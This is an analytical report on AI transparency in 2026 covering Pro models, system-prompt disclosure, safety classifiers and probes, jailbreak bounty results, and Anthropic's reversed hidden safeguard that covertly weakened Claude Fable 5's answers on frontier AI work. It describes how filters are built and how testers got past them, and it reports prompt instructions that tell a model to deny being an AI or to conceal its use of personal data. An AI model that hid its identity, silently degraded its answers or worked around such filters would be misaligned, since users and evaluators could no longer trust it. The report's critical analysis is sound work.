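On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) names only GPT-5.4 Thinking. In a blog post, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Parv Mahajan and a colleague objected that OpenAI had published no safety tests of Pro, which they said was probably the world's best system for some dangerous kinds of work, including biological research.

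They had come across the problem by accident when they ran a biology benchmark with GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, spent $6,000 and noticed that the scores were much higher. On the benchmark's questions about scientific figures, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 78.3% without tools. That was comparable to the score with tools of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released almost two months later. They found no published safety results to compare with their own.

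A commenter replied that a Pro model is probably the ordinary model with software that collects several lines of reasoning and picks the best. On this view, if the ordinary model is safe even when a malicious user runs it many times, Pro is safe too. The commenter cited OpenAI's earlier statement that o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3. OpenAI makes a similar argument in the GPT-5 system card, where it calls the safety results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies" for the Pro setting. Mahajan and his colleague corrected their post, acknowledging that the gap had existed since at least o3-pro and that others had noticed it first.

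They still recommended independent testing, because OpenAI had made an exception for GPT-5 itself and run its biology tests on the Pro setting as well. It did so because parallel runs can raise scores and the model was close to the level that OpenAI calls "High" risk. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether it had made the same check for GPT-5.4 Pro. Mahajan and his colleague also quoted Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then. He had criticised the lack of a system card for o3-pro, arguing that a card should cover more than the model.

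OpenAI's argument is weakest for tests of ability, because parallel runs are meant to improve ability. It can also fail for tests of refusal. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99 times in 100, the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts complies is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. Whether the user sees that attempt depends on the selection step, which OpenAI has not described. The danger from GPT-5.4 Pro was probably small. Mahajan and his colleague considered a catastrophic risk highly unlikely, mainly because OpenAI's filters also cover that model.

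OpenAI partly addressed its critics' concerns the following month. In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the Pro version is the same model with parallel compute. OpenAI still generally used the ordinary model's results as proxies for Pro's, but tested Pro separately where it judged that parallel compute could materially change the risk.

The price of GPT-5.4 Pro gives a rough clue to the number of runs. *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking challenge Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* lists output prices of $180 per million tokens for Pro and $15 for the standard model, and input prices of $30 and $2.50. Pro costs exactly 12 times as much in both cases. That would fit about a dozen runs at the same profit margin, but OpenAI could equally have chosen the multiple for commercial reasons.

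### Who publishes system prompts

System prompts need no special hardware or training, so a firm can use them to change a product's behaviour in minutes. Hidden instructions became a public controversy in February 2024, when Google's Gemini drew German soldiers of 1943 as Black and Asian people. Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people, and Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to allow for cases where a range was clearly wrong. Users suspected that Gemini was adding words to their prompts, as DALL-E 2 had apparently done in 2022. "Tuned" could refer to that or to training, and Google did not publish the instructions.

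Anthropic began publishing system prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps in August 2024 and promised to log changes. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) counted nine updates across five newer models by November 2025. It found no system prompts published by OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta for their leading systems.

xAI followed Anthropic after an embarrassment. On 14 May 2025 Grok's account on X began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI explained that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, telling Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic. It did not name the person, but it promised stricter review of changes and started to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub.

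After Grok posted antisemitic messages in July, readers could see from the published prompts that xAI had recently added an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, and that it then removed the instruction. xAI later blamed a change in the code that feeds the bot, which it described as independent of the language model. Readers could not check that explanation using the public prompts.

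Even firms that publish their prompts leave parts out. Anthropic's published text omits descriptions of the tools Claude can use. In August 2025 people found prompts for Grok's optional personas, including an instruction to act as a "crazy conspiracist".

### An audit of 88 products

In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined the system prompts of 88 commercial products, including chatbots, coding assistants and agents. They took the prompts from six public collections of leaked or disclosed texts and judged individual instructions, ignoring those that a product needs to work.

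Claude Opus 4.6 proposed labels under eight headings, such as honesty about being an AI, privacy, and respect for the user's choices. Six trained annotators then checked the proposals, and three experts made the final decisions. An instruction could count as protective of users or as problematic, but it counted as problematic only if all three experts agreed.

The results contain 2,346 protective labels and 74 problematic ones, a total of 2,420, although the abstract gives a total of 3,249 instructions. All but one of the products had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 covered all eight headings. In 34 products, or 39%, at least one instruction worked against users. One read, "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant." Another instructed the model to include personal information in its answers without revealing that it had access to that information.

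Anthropic's products averaged 62.3 protective labels and 0.1 problematic ones, while those of Venice, a firm that sells a lightly restricted chatbot, averaged 2 protective labels and 3 problematic ones. Such counts favour long prompts. Between 2024 and the end of 2025, the average number of protective labels rose from 15 to 38, but the average prompt grew from about 9,000 to more than 30,000 characters, so protective instructions became less dense. A model may also behave well because of its training, without an instruction.

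The sample also probably over-represents products whose prompts leak easily. Only 50 of its 88 prompts had a counterpart for the same product in another collection, and only 22 of those 50 overlapped with their counterpart by more than 70%. Some mismatches reflect different dates or missing tool descriptions.

Lin and colleagues accept that firms have some legitimate reasons to keep prompts private, because publishing them can help attackers and reveal design choices. They propose that independent auditors review prompts in confidence before release and that the public sees only whether a product passed. This would suit prompts that describe safeguards. Secrecy is harder to defend for an instruction to conceal the use of personal data, because keeping it secret protects neither the public nor a valuable design.

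### Whether researchers can credit the model

A researcher who tests a chatbot is testing its system prompt, router, tools and filters along with its model. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that people outside the firm cannot reliably attribute the chatbot's behaviour to its model.

They define a language model narrowly, as a system that calculates probabilities for the next word. A closed product adds other components before and after that calculation, and any of them can change the answer. For example, a calculator improves arithmetic, and even small differences in a prompt can alter a model's output considerably. Outsiders cannot remove these components or hold them constant, so when one product beats another, they cannot know whether it has the better model.

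Firms sometimes change products without announcing it, and they retire old versions, so nobody can repeat experiments run on those versions. Many tests of a model's confidence or grammar also require the full set of probabilities behind its text, which closed products do not return.

Michaelov and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to decide whether numbers were prime. Scores changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, later found that the test had used only prime numbers. When they added composite numbers, they found that the models were mostly guessing, and that GPT-4's usual guess had changed from "prime" to "not prime". GPT-4's lower score therefore probably did not reflect a loss of mathematical ability.

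Mahajan's mistake with GPT-5.2 Pro is a more recent example. The biology scores probably came from running the same model several times, but someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that OpenAI had trained a more knowledgeable model.

Researchers can remove much of this uncertainty by using the API. GPT-5's API gives direct access to the reasoning models, bypassing ChatGPT's router, and OpenAI offers dated versions of some models. But Michaelov and colleagues argue that the provider still controls how the model picks each word from its probabilities, can add hidden steps and eventually withdraws dated versions. OpenAI has already withdrawn both GPT-3.5 versions used in the prime-number test.

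Another reply is that some components have too little effect to explain a large result. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI wrote that system prompts have "a more limited impact on model outputs" than changes to training after the first stage. OpenAI had experience of both, because it had withdrawn an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025 and had also adjusted the model's system prompt. A hidden prompt is therefore unlikely to explain a very large improvement in mathematics. But this reply does not cover tools or parallel runs, and Grok's behaviour in May 2025 showed that one instruction can transform what a chatbot says about politics.

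Researchers can also study the product for its own sake. Michaelov and colleagues agree that research on how chatbots affect people should use the systems people have. They also accept the use of closed products to show that a task is possible and to produce solutions that people can check, such as mathematical proofs. Their argument is therefore strongest against studies that try to explain why a product behaves as it does. A hospital choosing between two products can still use a dated comparison of the whole systems, provided that it repeats the test after updates.

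Firms can report results for separate components without publishing the components' designs. In its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy even without the other parts of its safety system. Outsiders have to trust the figure, but it applies to the model alone. Firms could publish similar figures for a model with and without parallel runs, or with and without its usual system prompt.

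### What the flagship products disclose

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. By then it relied less on automatic routing, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) describes controls for choosing a model and how much reasoning it does. The notes also disclose that a monitor checks whether Astra may have misunderstood its instructions and can pause or stop the conversation. OpenAI applies this monitoring whenever Astra uses tools outside the company. The Next Web (2026) reported that safety monitoring requires 20% more computation and that a Pro version would follow. The most informative description of a Pro version is still the one for GPT-5.5, which discloses the use of parallel compute but not the number of runs.

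Anthropic publishes a core system prompt for Claude Fable 5.2 and labels replies from a fallback model, but it keeps some feature-dependent instructions private. Google has given a general explanation of how Deep Think, Gemini's most expensive mode, works, but as of November 2025 it still had not published a system prompt for Gemini.

All three firms have documented some agent products separately from their models. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four products in the AI Agent Index, a survey of AI agents, had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

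## Published designs of safety filters, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic does not publish the size of its Claude models, but it has published the rules, training method and error rates of a filter it built to guard them. OpenAI also describes its filters in more detail than the models behind them.

In 2023 firms disclosed much less about filters. The GPT-4 system card described them only in outline. OpenAI used classifiers to find content that broke its policies, offered some of them to developers, and had begun using GPT-4 to help write content rules and label training examples.

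Firms had more reason to describe their filters once their models could give real help with dangerous work. A developer can argue that a weak model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities. According to the blog post *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, OpenAI's case for releasing ChatGPT agent in July 2025 was the first to depend on its safeguards instead. Outsiders cannot assess such a case without knowing something about the safeguards. Anthropic developed its filter to meet commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling more capable models.

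A firm also loses little commercially by publishing a filter's design. Customers pay for the model, and rivals can learn very little from the design about how the model works.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described a filter that learns from a "constitution", a written list of what to block and what to allow. The version for chemical weapons prohibits acquiring restricted chemicals but allows explaining high-school chemistry. It includes many harmless subjects, from cooking to water purification, because a filter that learned only what to block might flag all chemistry.

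Anthropic then had language models turn the rules into training examples. A model without the usual training to refuse wrote requests on each subject, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed any refusals. Software translated and rephrased the examples so that the filter would learn to recognise the same content in different wording. Anthropic also added harmless conversations from contractors rather than from its customers. When a new danger appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples.

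The filter consists of two language models that Anthropic retrained as classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads the answer as Claude writes it and estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the filter stops the answer at that point.

Training the output classifier posed a problem, because a product cannot take back a decision to stop. The highest estimate so far therefore matters more than the latest one, but training on the highest estimate alone was unstable. Sharma and colleagues combined the two:

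p = (1 − ω) × pₜ + ω × max(p₁, …, pₜ)

Here pₜ is the estimate after token t. The weight ω starts at 0, so training first uses the latest estimate, and rises to 1 by three-quarters of the way through.

### Two tests of two different systems

Anthropic first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people, about 183 of whom took an active part, to try to get past it. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get Claude to answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic estimates that the testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying. No jailbreak in their 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model.

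One report seemed to succeed because a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. Readers cannot find this sort of mistake in a published design, because it lies in how the firm installed the filter.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. Anthropic therefore built a second version from a smaller model, added harmless subjects to the rules and set new thresholds. In tests on automatically generated attacks, including types absent from the training data, the share that succeeded fell from 86% to under 5%. The filter added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

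These are good results, but Sharma and colleagues measured them on different systems. The version that people attacked refused far too much, and they tested the practical version only with automated attacks. The refusal figure is based on only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions, so the average understates the effect on chemists.

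### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate filter can be wrong most of the times it flags a request. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 95 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 9% of the flagged requests would be harmful. If it wrongly flagged 0.38% of the harmless requests, it would flag about 3,800 of them, and the share of flagged requests that are harmful would fall to about 2%.

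Most of the filter's alarms are false because harmful requests are rare. Catching all 100 harmful requests instead of 95 would add only five correct alarms and leave the 1,000 false ones. A firm that punished every flagged user would therefore punish mostly innocent people. Handing a flagged request to a weaker model, as Claude now does, is a more proportionate response to a single alarm.

### The successor: Constitutional Classifiers++

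A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a filter that takes much less compute to run. The earlier design's output classifier checked answers without the request, so it could miss those that are recognisably harmful only alongside it. The researchers first corrected this with an "exchange classifier" that checks both together, but it took about 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers.

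To reduce the compute required, the researchers split the work into two stages. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. A false alarm at the first stage only leads to a second check, so the first classifier can be weaker and flag exchanges more readily.

The saving is easy to calculate. Suppose a filter costs 20% as much computation as the model it guards. If it sees only the 5% of traffic that a probe passes on, and the probe costs 1%, the total is

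1% + 5% × 20% = 2%

In Anthropic's first two-stage version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the first stage takes 0.33 and the second takes 0.10. The first stage therefore accounts for 77% of the total, which matches the share the paper reports. Any large further saving had to come from a first stage that used less compute.

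Anthropic found one in the calculations that Claude already performs. As a network processes text, it produces a list of numbers, called activations, at every layer for every token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

The a's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. A higher z means the text looks more harmful. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a network with 46 layers and a width of 4,096, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

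The paper takes these example figures from Gemma, an open model made by Google. Giving Claude's own layer count and width would have revealed its architecture. The paper also says little about one of Anthropic's internal models, only that it is about a third the size of a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic could therefore explain the filter thoroughly without disclosing the design of the model that the filter reads.

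Two changes to training made the probe more reliable. The first averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word cannot trigger an alarm. The second gives more weight to the places where the probe is most confident of harm. Each training label covers a whole conversation, so two conversations with the same harmless opening get different labels if only one later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout that opening. With the weighting, the probe can score the opening as harmless without a penalty.

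On stored attacks, the probe almost matched the classifier built from Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. In the final system it therefore only passes exchanges on. For those exchanges, the two scores form an ensemble:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 0.65, so a strong sign of harm from one can outweigh a weak sign of safety from the other. The combination worked better than two ordinary classifiers because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

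The paper compares four designs and defines a serious failure as an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Anthropic ran the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. The probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal.

| Design | Computation, compared with the earlier design | Serious failures per million test queries | Real requests refused |
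|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The firmest result is that the final system needs about a fortieth of the computation of the exchange classifier. If the earlier design added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, as in the 2025 paper, the new one would add less than 1%.

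Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper. The improvement is smaller when measured against their own rebuilt version of the earlier design, which had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two designs before it.

The figures for serious failures are based on very few cases. Testers found one failure in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the earlier design's rate they would have found three or four, so luck could explain the difference. The evidence of improvement is stronger for the three newer designs combined, which had eight failures in almost a million queries, compared with about 19 expected at the earlier rate.

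No tester found a method that got the final system to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. But the paper reports that experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, after substantial effort and with automated tools.

### OpenAI's two-stage monitors

In June 2025, OpenAI announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* monitors across all products that used its most advanced models. A month later, it described the monitors' design in the system card for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use software for its user.

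The first stage of OpenAI's system is a fast classifier that decides whether a text is about biology, whereas Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of harm. If the text is about biology, a reasoning model decides which category of OpenAI's rules it belongs to. The main categories are help with weapons, high-risk work that could also serve medicine, and general scientific explanation. The system checks the user's messages, the agent's use of outside tools and the final answer.

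For each stage, OpenAI published recall, the share of relevant cases that a filter catches, and precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. The company set the first stage to catch at least 95% of texts about biology, and in tests it caught 96.0%, with a precision of 73.7%. On deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning model had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7%. OpenAI said it had accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cases. The 64.7% does not apply to real conversations, because harmful requests are much rarer there than in such a test.

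GPT-5 came out a month later with the same monitors, and OpenAI reprinted the same figures without testing the monitors again. The GPT-5 card added details about the API. Programmers can attach a code to each of their users, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole app. For users it has already flagged, OpenAI may hold back an answer until the monitor has checked it.

By July 2026, OpenAI was using the same two stages for both biology and cybersecurity, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). They include a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, a safety classifier whose weights OpenAI has published. OpenAI had also added classifiers that read the model's activations, much like Anthropic's probes, to the two larger GPT-5.6 models. If these detect a likely problem, the answer pauses while a separate check decides whether to block it. Researchers had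 studied probes for about ten years, so OpenAI did not necessarily get the idea from Anthropic, whose paper came out six months before OpenAI added these classifiers.

The GPT-5.6 card reports that the monitors' recall was 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity, but it doesn't give their precision. OpenAI also reported that the new cyber safeguards for Sol, the largest model, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than before, but without the precision, a security engineer can't tell how much of that activity was legitimate work. The card also reports that Sol without its filters answered 98.9% of harmless biology questions in one test, and OpenAI could have reported the same measure for the monitors.

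OpenAI disclosed less in *Path to Astra* (2026), its announcement of GPT-6 Astra. It reports that the model itself refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For accounts OpenAI considers risky, the model refuses a wider range of requests and the monitors take more context into account. OpenAI gives no error rates for the monitors but warns that they may stop legitimate work, including work that seems unrelated to security.

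### What Google publishes, and how the firms compare

Google has published several safety filters but has disclosed less about the ones used with Gemini. In 2024 it released ShieldGemma, open-weight classifiers, and explained how it had used a language model to help write their training examples. In Gemini's API, programmers can choose how strictly to block four kinds of content, such as harassment.

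*Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), by Google DeepMind researchers, came closer to describing a live filter. It covers probes that detect requests for help with cyber attacks. The researchers found that probes often failed on texts much longer than those they were trained on, and that combining a probe with a language model gave the best accuracy for the cost. These findings informed the probes Google uses in Gemini, but those may differ from the ones in the paper.

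| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics covered | Publishes its full rules for chemical weapons | Publishes the main categories, withholds the exact policy text | Names the four kinds of content that programmers can adjust |
| Thresholds | Gives target rates of false alarms | Gave a minimum recall for the biology classifier in 2025 | Offers levels of strictness |
| Error rates | Gives successful attacks and refusals of real requests | Gave recall and precision in 2025, only recall for GPT-5.6 | Gives results for ShieldGemma and research probes |
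| Training data | Explains how models write the examples | Describes the test examples | Explains the method for ShieldGemma |
| Action taken | Stops the answer or switches models | Pauses or blocks the answer, may ban the account | Blocks the prompt or the answer |

Anthropic's disclosure is the most useful for judging a filter, because it covers refusals of real requests and the computation the filter requires. But it describes the filter for Sonnet 4.5, and the filters on newer Claude models may differ.

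### Should a filter's design be secret?

All three firms withhold some information. Sharma and colleagues left out certain details "to preserve system security", and OpenAI's system cards summarise internal reports that contain information useful to attackers. The reasoning is that someone who understands a filter needs fewer attempts to find what it misses, and is therefore less likely to be caught.

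Cryptographers have long followed a different principle. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key remains secret. Designs leak, so a defence that depends on keeping its design secret is weak. Publishing a design also lets outsiders find mistakes before an enemy does.

The principle applies only partly to filters, which have no key in the strict sense. The closest equivalents are the filter's parameters and its exact threshold. Someone who had both could test any number of requests without the firm seeing the failed attempts. The firm can replace both by retraining the filter, much as it would change a key. Knowing the general design helps an attacker less, and refusals already reveal roughly which topics the filter covers.

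The tests fit this distinction fairly well. Anthropic described the design of its prototype to the testers, and they still found no universal jailbreak, although the prototype's extreme caution made their task harder. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, received much more information from OpenAI for GPT-5.6, including the exact policy wording, the monitor's reasoning and immediate reports of what the classifiers had flagged. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones it received, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

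OpenAI wrote in the ChatGPT agent card that such access made weaknesses easier to find than they would be for malicious users. That is a good reason to keep the monitor's reasoning and live feedback from the public. But the institute's testers are also unusually skilled. None of these tests compared equally skilled attackers with and without inside information, so they do not show how much protection the secrecy provides.

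The security argument for withholding information doesn't apply to false alarm rates, because knowing that a filter wrongly blocks one harmless request in a thousand doesn't help anyone get a harmful request past it. OpenAI published its monitors' precision in 2025 and has not explained why it left the figure out for GPT-5.6. The reason may be competition, since customers may prefer a product that interrupts them less, but buyers need the figure to judge how often a product will interrupt them.

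Whether to tell users that a filter has acted is a harder question, because attackers can also learn from a notice which attempts failed. But by the arithmetic above, most flagged users are probably innocent, and without a notice they may mistake a weakened answer for the model's best. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions by Astra can prompt ChatGPT users to review a paused task before it continues, and Claude's apps label replies from a fallback model. In June 2026, however, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with limits that users could not see.

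## The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had made generally available, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, went only to a small group of vetted partners. Fable 5 had new safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and frontier AI development (work on the most advanced models). Users saw a notice when any of these safeguards took effect, except the one for frontier AI development.

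### 9 June: the announcement and page 13

In its launch post, Anthropic explained the visible safeguards at length. Classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When they flag a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in less than 5% of sessions. The company had made the classifiers cautious so that it could release the model sooner, and it warned that they would flag some harmless requests. For the time being, most biology and chemistry questions would go to Opus 4.8.

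Anthropic set out in the post to discuss each new safeguard, but left out the one for frontier AI development. Axios' launch-day report, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), also described only the visible rerouting. The hidden safeguard appeared in the 319-page system card, on page 13 according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

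Anthropic has since rewritten that passage, but Willison (2026) copied the original. According to the original, these safeguards "will not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would answer the request less effectively rather than hand it to another model. The examples of targeted work were building pretraining pipelines (the software for a model's first and largest training stage), building infrastructure to spread training over many machines, and designing chips for machine learning.

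Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those organisations would have a much larger share of their requests affected. If every organisation sent the same amount of traffic, and all the affected requests came from 0.1% of them, the safeguard would affect 30% of those organisations' requests. AI developers probably send more traffic than most customers, which would lower the share, but it could still be hundreds of times the overall rate.

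### Three ways to weaken an answer

The system card named prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as methods, but introduced them with "such as", so Anthropic may have used others. The passage did not specify how much worse the answers would be.

OpenAI had apparently used prompt modification, also called prompt rewriting, with DALL-E 2. If an engineer asked how to divide a training run among 10,000 chips, software could add an instruction to the prompt to discuss only general principles.

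A steering vector changes the model's activations, which Anthropic's probes only read. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers to them:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the steering vector and α sets its strength. A common way to find v is to run the model on two contrasting sets of texts and subtract one set's average activations from the other's. Suppose a layer has three activations, which average (3, 1, 2) for detailed engineering advice and (1, 1, 4) for vague advice. Subtracting the first average from the second gives v = (−2, 0, 2). With α = 0.5, activations of (4, 2, 1) would become (3, 2, 2), and the answer would tend to be vaguer.

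Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the model's own weights alone. In LoRA, a widely used version, the addition to a square table of weights W is the product of two thin tables:

W′ = W + BA

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W holds about 16.8 million weights. If matrix B is 4,096 by 8 and matrix A is 8 by 4,096, together they hold 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. A firm can therefore train a small addition that makes the model worse at one kind of work and switch it on only for certain requests.

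Fable 5 still produces the answer under any of these methods, so a label with the model's name would be accurate but would not reveal the safeguard. However, the methods are hard to control. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of what the company calls apparent distress in the model. Anthropic found no increase in those signs with the version it launched.

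### The reasons in the card

Anthropic gave a safety reason and a contractual one. In its February 2026 risk report, the company had raised the concern that its models would speed up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. It was uncertain how severe this risk was. The contractual reason was that its terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic wrote that enforcing the ban through safeguards "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms".

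These reasons would justify different restrictions. Concern about missing safeguards is a reason to restrict only reckless developers, while a ban on competing models applies to careful ones too. The safeguard selected requests by subject, so it would have treated careful and reckless laboratories alike. That fits the contractual reason better, although Anthropic could hardly have judged a customer's safety practices from its prompts. The card also has a section on the initial version of what its heading calls "competitive use safeguards".

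Anthropic's test results make the safety reason look less urgent. The company judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its research staff, and it had seen no sustained doubling of its pace of progress because of AI. However, a model that falls short of causing such a doubling can still help a rival considerably.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that Anthropic had the policy backwards. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he proposed that the laboratory with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier research and should give everyone else access to it. The frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. Anthropic instead kept its best model for its own research and weakened it for others. Howard's rule would work only if each new leader accepted it, and Anthropic could reply that its own research is safer than its rivals'. Still, his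 objection shows that the safeguard could at most slow Anthropic's competitors, not Anthropic itself.

### What the critics objected to

Jonathon Ready, who runs a small travel app, helped spread the passage on the day of the release. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) pointed out that a programmer who gets bad advice on an AI component can't tell whether the model was confused, the problem has no solution, or a hidden policy has taken effect. Each cause calls for a different response. A confused model may do better with a clearer question, while a programmer who has run into a hidden policy should use another tool.

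How much this matters depends on the user. Suppose Fable 5 gives a poor answer to 5% of requests for ordinary reasons, and the safeguard makes every answer it affects a poor one. Then 10,000 average requests would produce about 500 ordinary failures and three caused by the safeguard, so less than 1% of poor answers would be deliberate. In an organisation where the safeguard affected 30% of requests, about 90% of poor answers would be deliberate. An individual customer could not find out which of these situations it was in.

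Ready also feared that ordinary product development would trigger the safeguard. He had trained his own reranker, a model that reorders search results, and was adapting CLIP, which had been frontier research five years earlier. His work was far from Anthropic's examples, so it probably would not have triggered the safeguard. But the card gave no clear boundary, and users could not report false alarms because they could not see when the safeguard was active.

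Outside evaluations would have become less credible too. Researchers already struggle to separate a model's behaviour from that of the system around it, and a hidden safeguard adds a component that acts on only some test questions. Evaluators can take a visible safeguard into account when they interpret a score. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Anthropic reported that 20.9% of Fable's attempts triggered a fallback to Opus 4.8, which helps to explain the gap. FrontierSWE, another benchmark in the card, includes the design of new methods for training models. If the hidden safeguard had acted during such a test, an outside evaluator would have seen only a lower score and might have underestimated the model's capability. That mistake would matter most in a test of whether a model can speed up AI research, which is one of the dangers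 that evaluators try to measure.

In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, but asked why AI research had not received a similar one. He thought the difference suggested that the company was protecting its competitive position. He also called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user "categorically misaligned". The card lends that remark some support, because in it Anthropic assesses the risk that a misaligned model might undermine research at other AI developers, and the hidden safeguard was a limited, deliberate version of this by Anthropic itself.

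Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that people who usually support safety measures also criticized the policy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolies. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that the restrictions would hold back people who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. He also objected to the visible biology filter, so telling users about the hidden safeguard would have addressed only part of his complaint.

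### 10 and 11 June: the reversal

On Wednesday 10 June, Anthropic told Fortune and WIRED that it would make the safeguard visible. It apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The company's developer account then posted a fuller explanation on X, and Willison reproduced most of it.

Anthropic argued that people can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the notice disappears. To withstand this, the classifier has to cover a wider range of requests around the forbidden subject, which causes more false alarms, and making it robust takes time. An invisible safeguard gives no such feedback, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false alarms.

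The argument is sound, but it applies less well to the customers Anthropic was most worried about. A rival laboratory can run the code it receives, measure its training speed, and compare Fable 5's answers with those of other models. Anthropic had already warned it to do so in the system card. A student or a small company has less time and money for such checks and is more likely to trust the answer. A hidden safeguard can also do more damage than a refusal, because an engineer may spend days building on advice that Anthropic has deliberately weakened. If the classifier made a mistake, an innocent customer could lose days of work this way.

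Anthropic revised the card on 11 June and recorded the change in a changelog. The new text names Opus as the fallback and keeps both the safety reason and the contractual one. It drops the three methods and the estimate of 0.03%.

| | Cyber, biology and chemistry, distillation | Frontier AI development, original | Frontier AI development, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to a flagged request | Opus 4.8 answers | Fable 5 gives a weakened answer | Opus 4.8 answers |
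| What a user of Claude's apps sees | A notice | Nothing | A notice |
| Share affected, as Anthropic estimated it | Less than 5% of sessions | About 0.03% of traffic | No figure |

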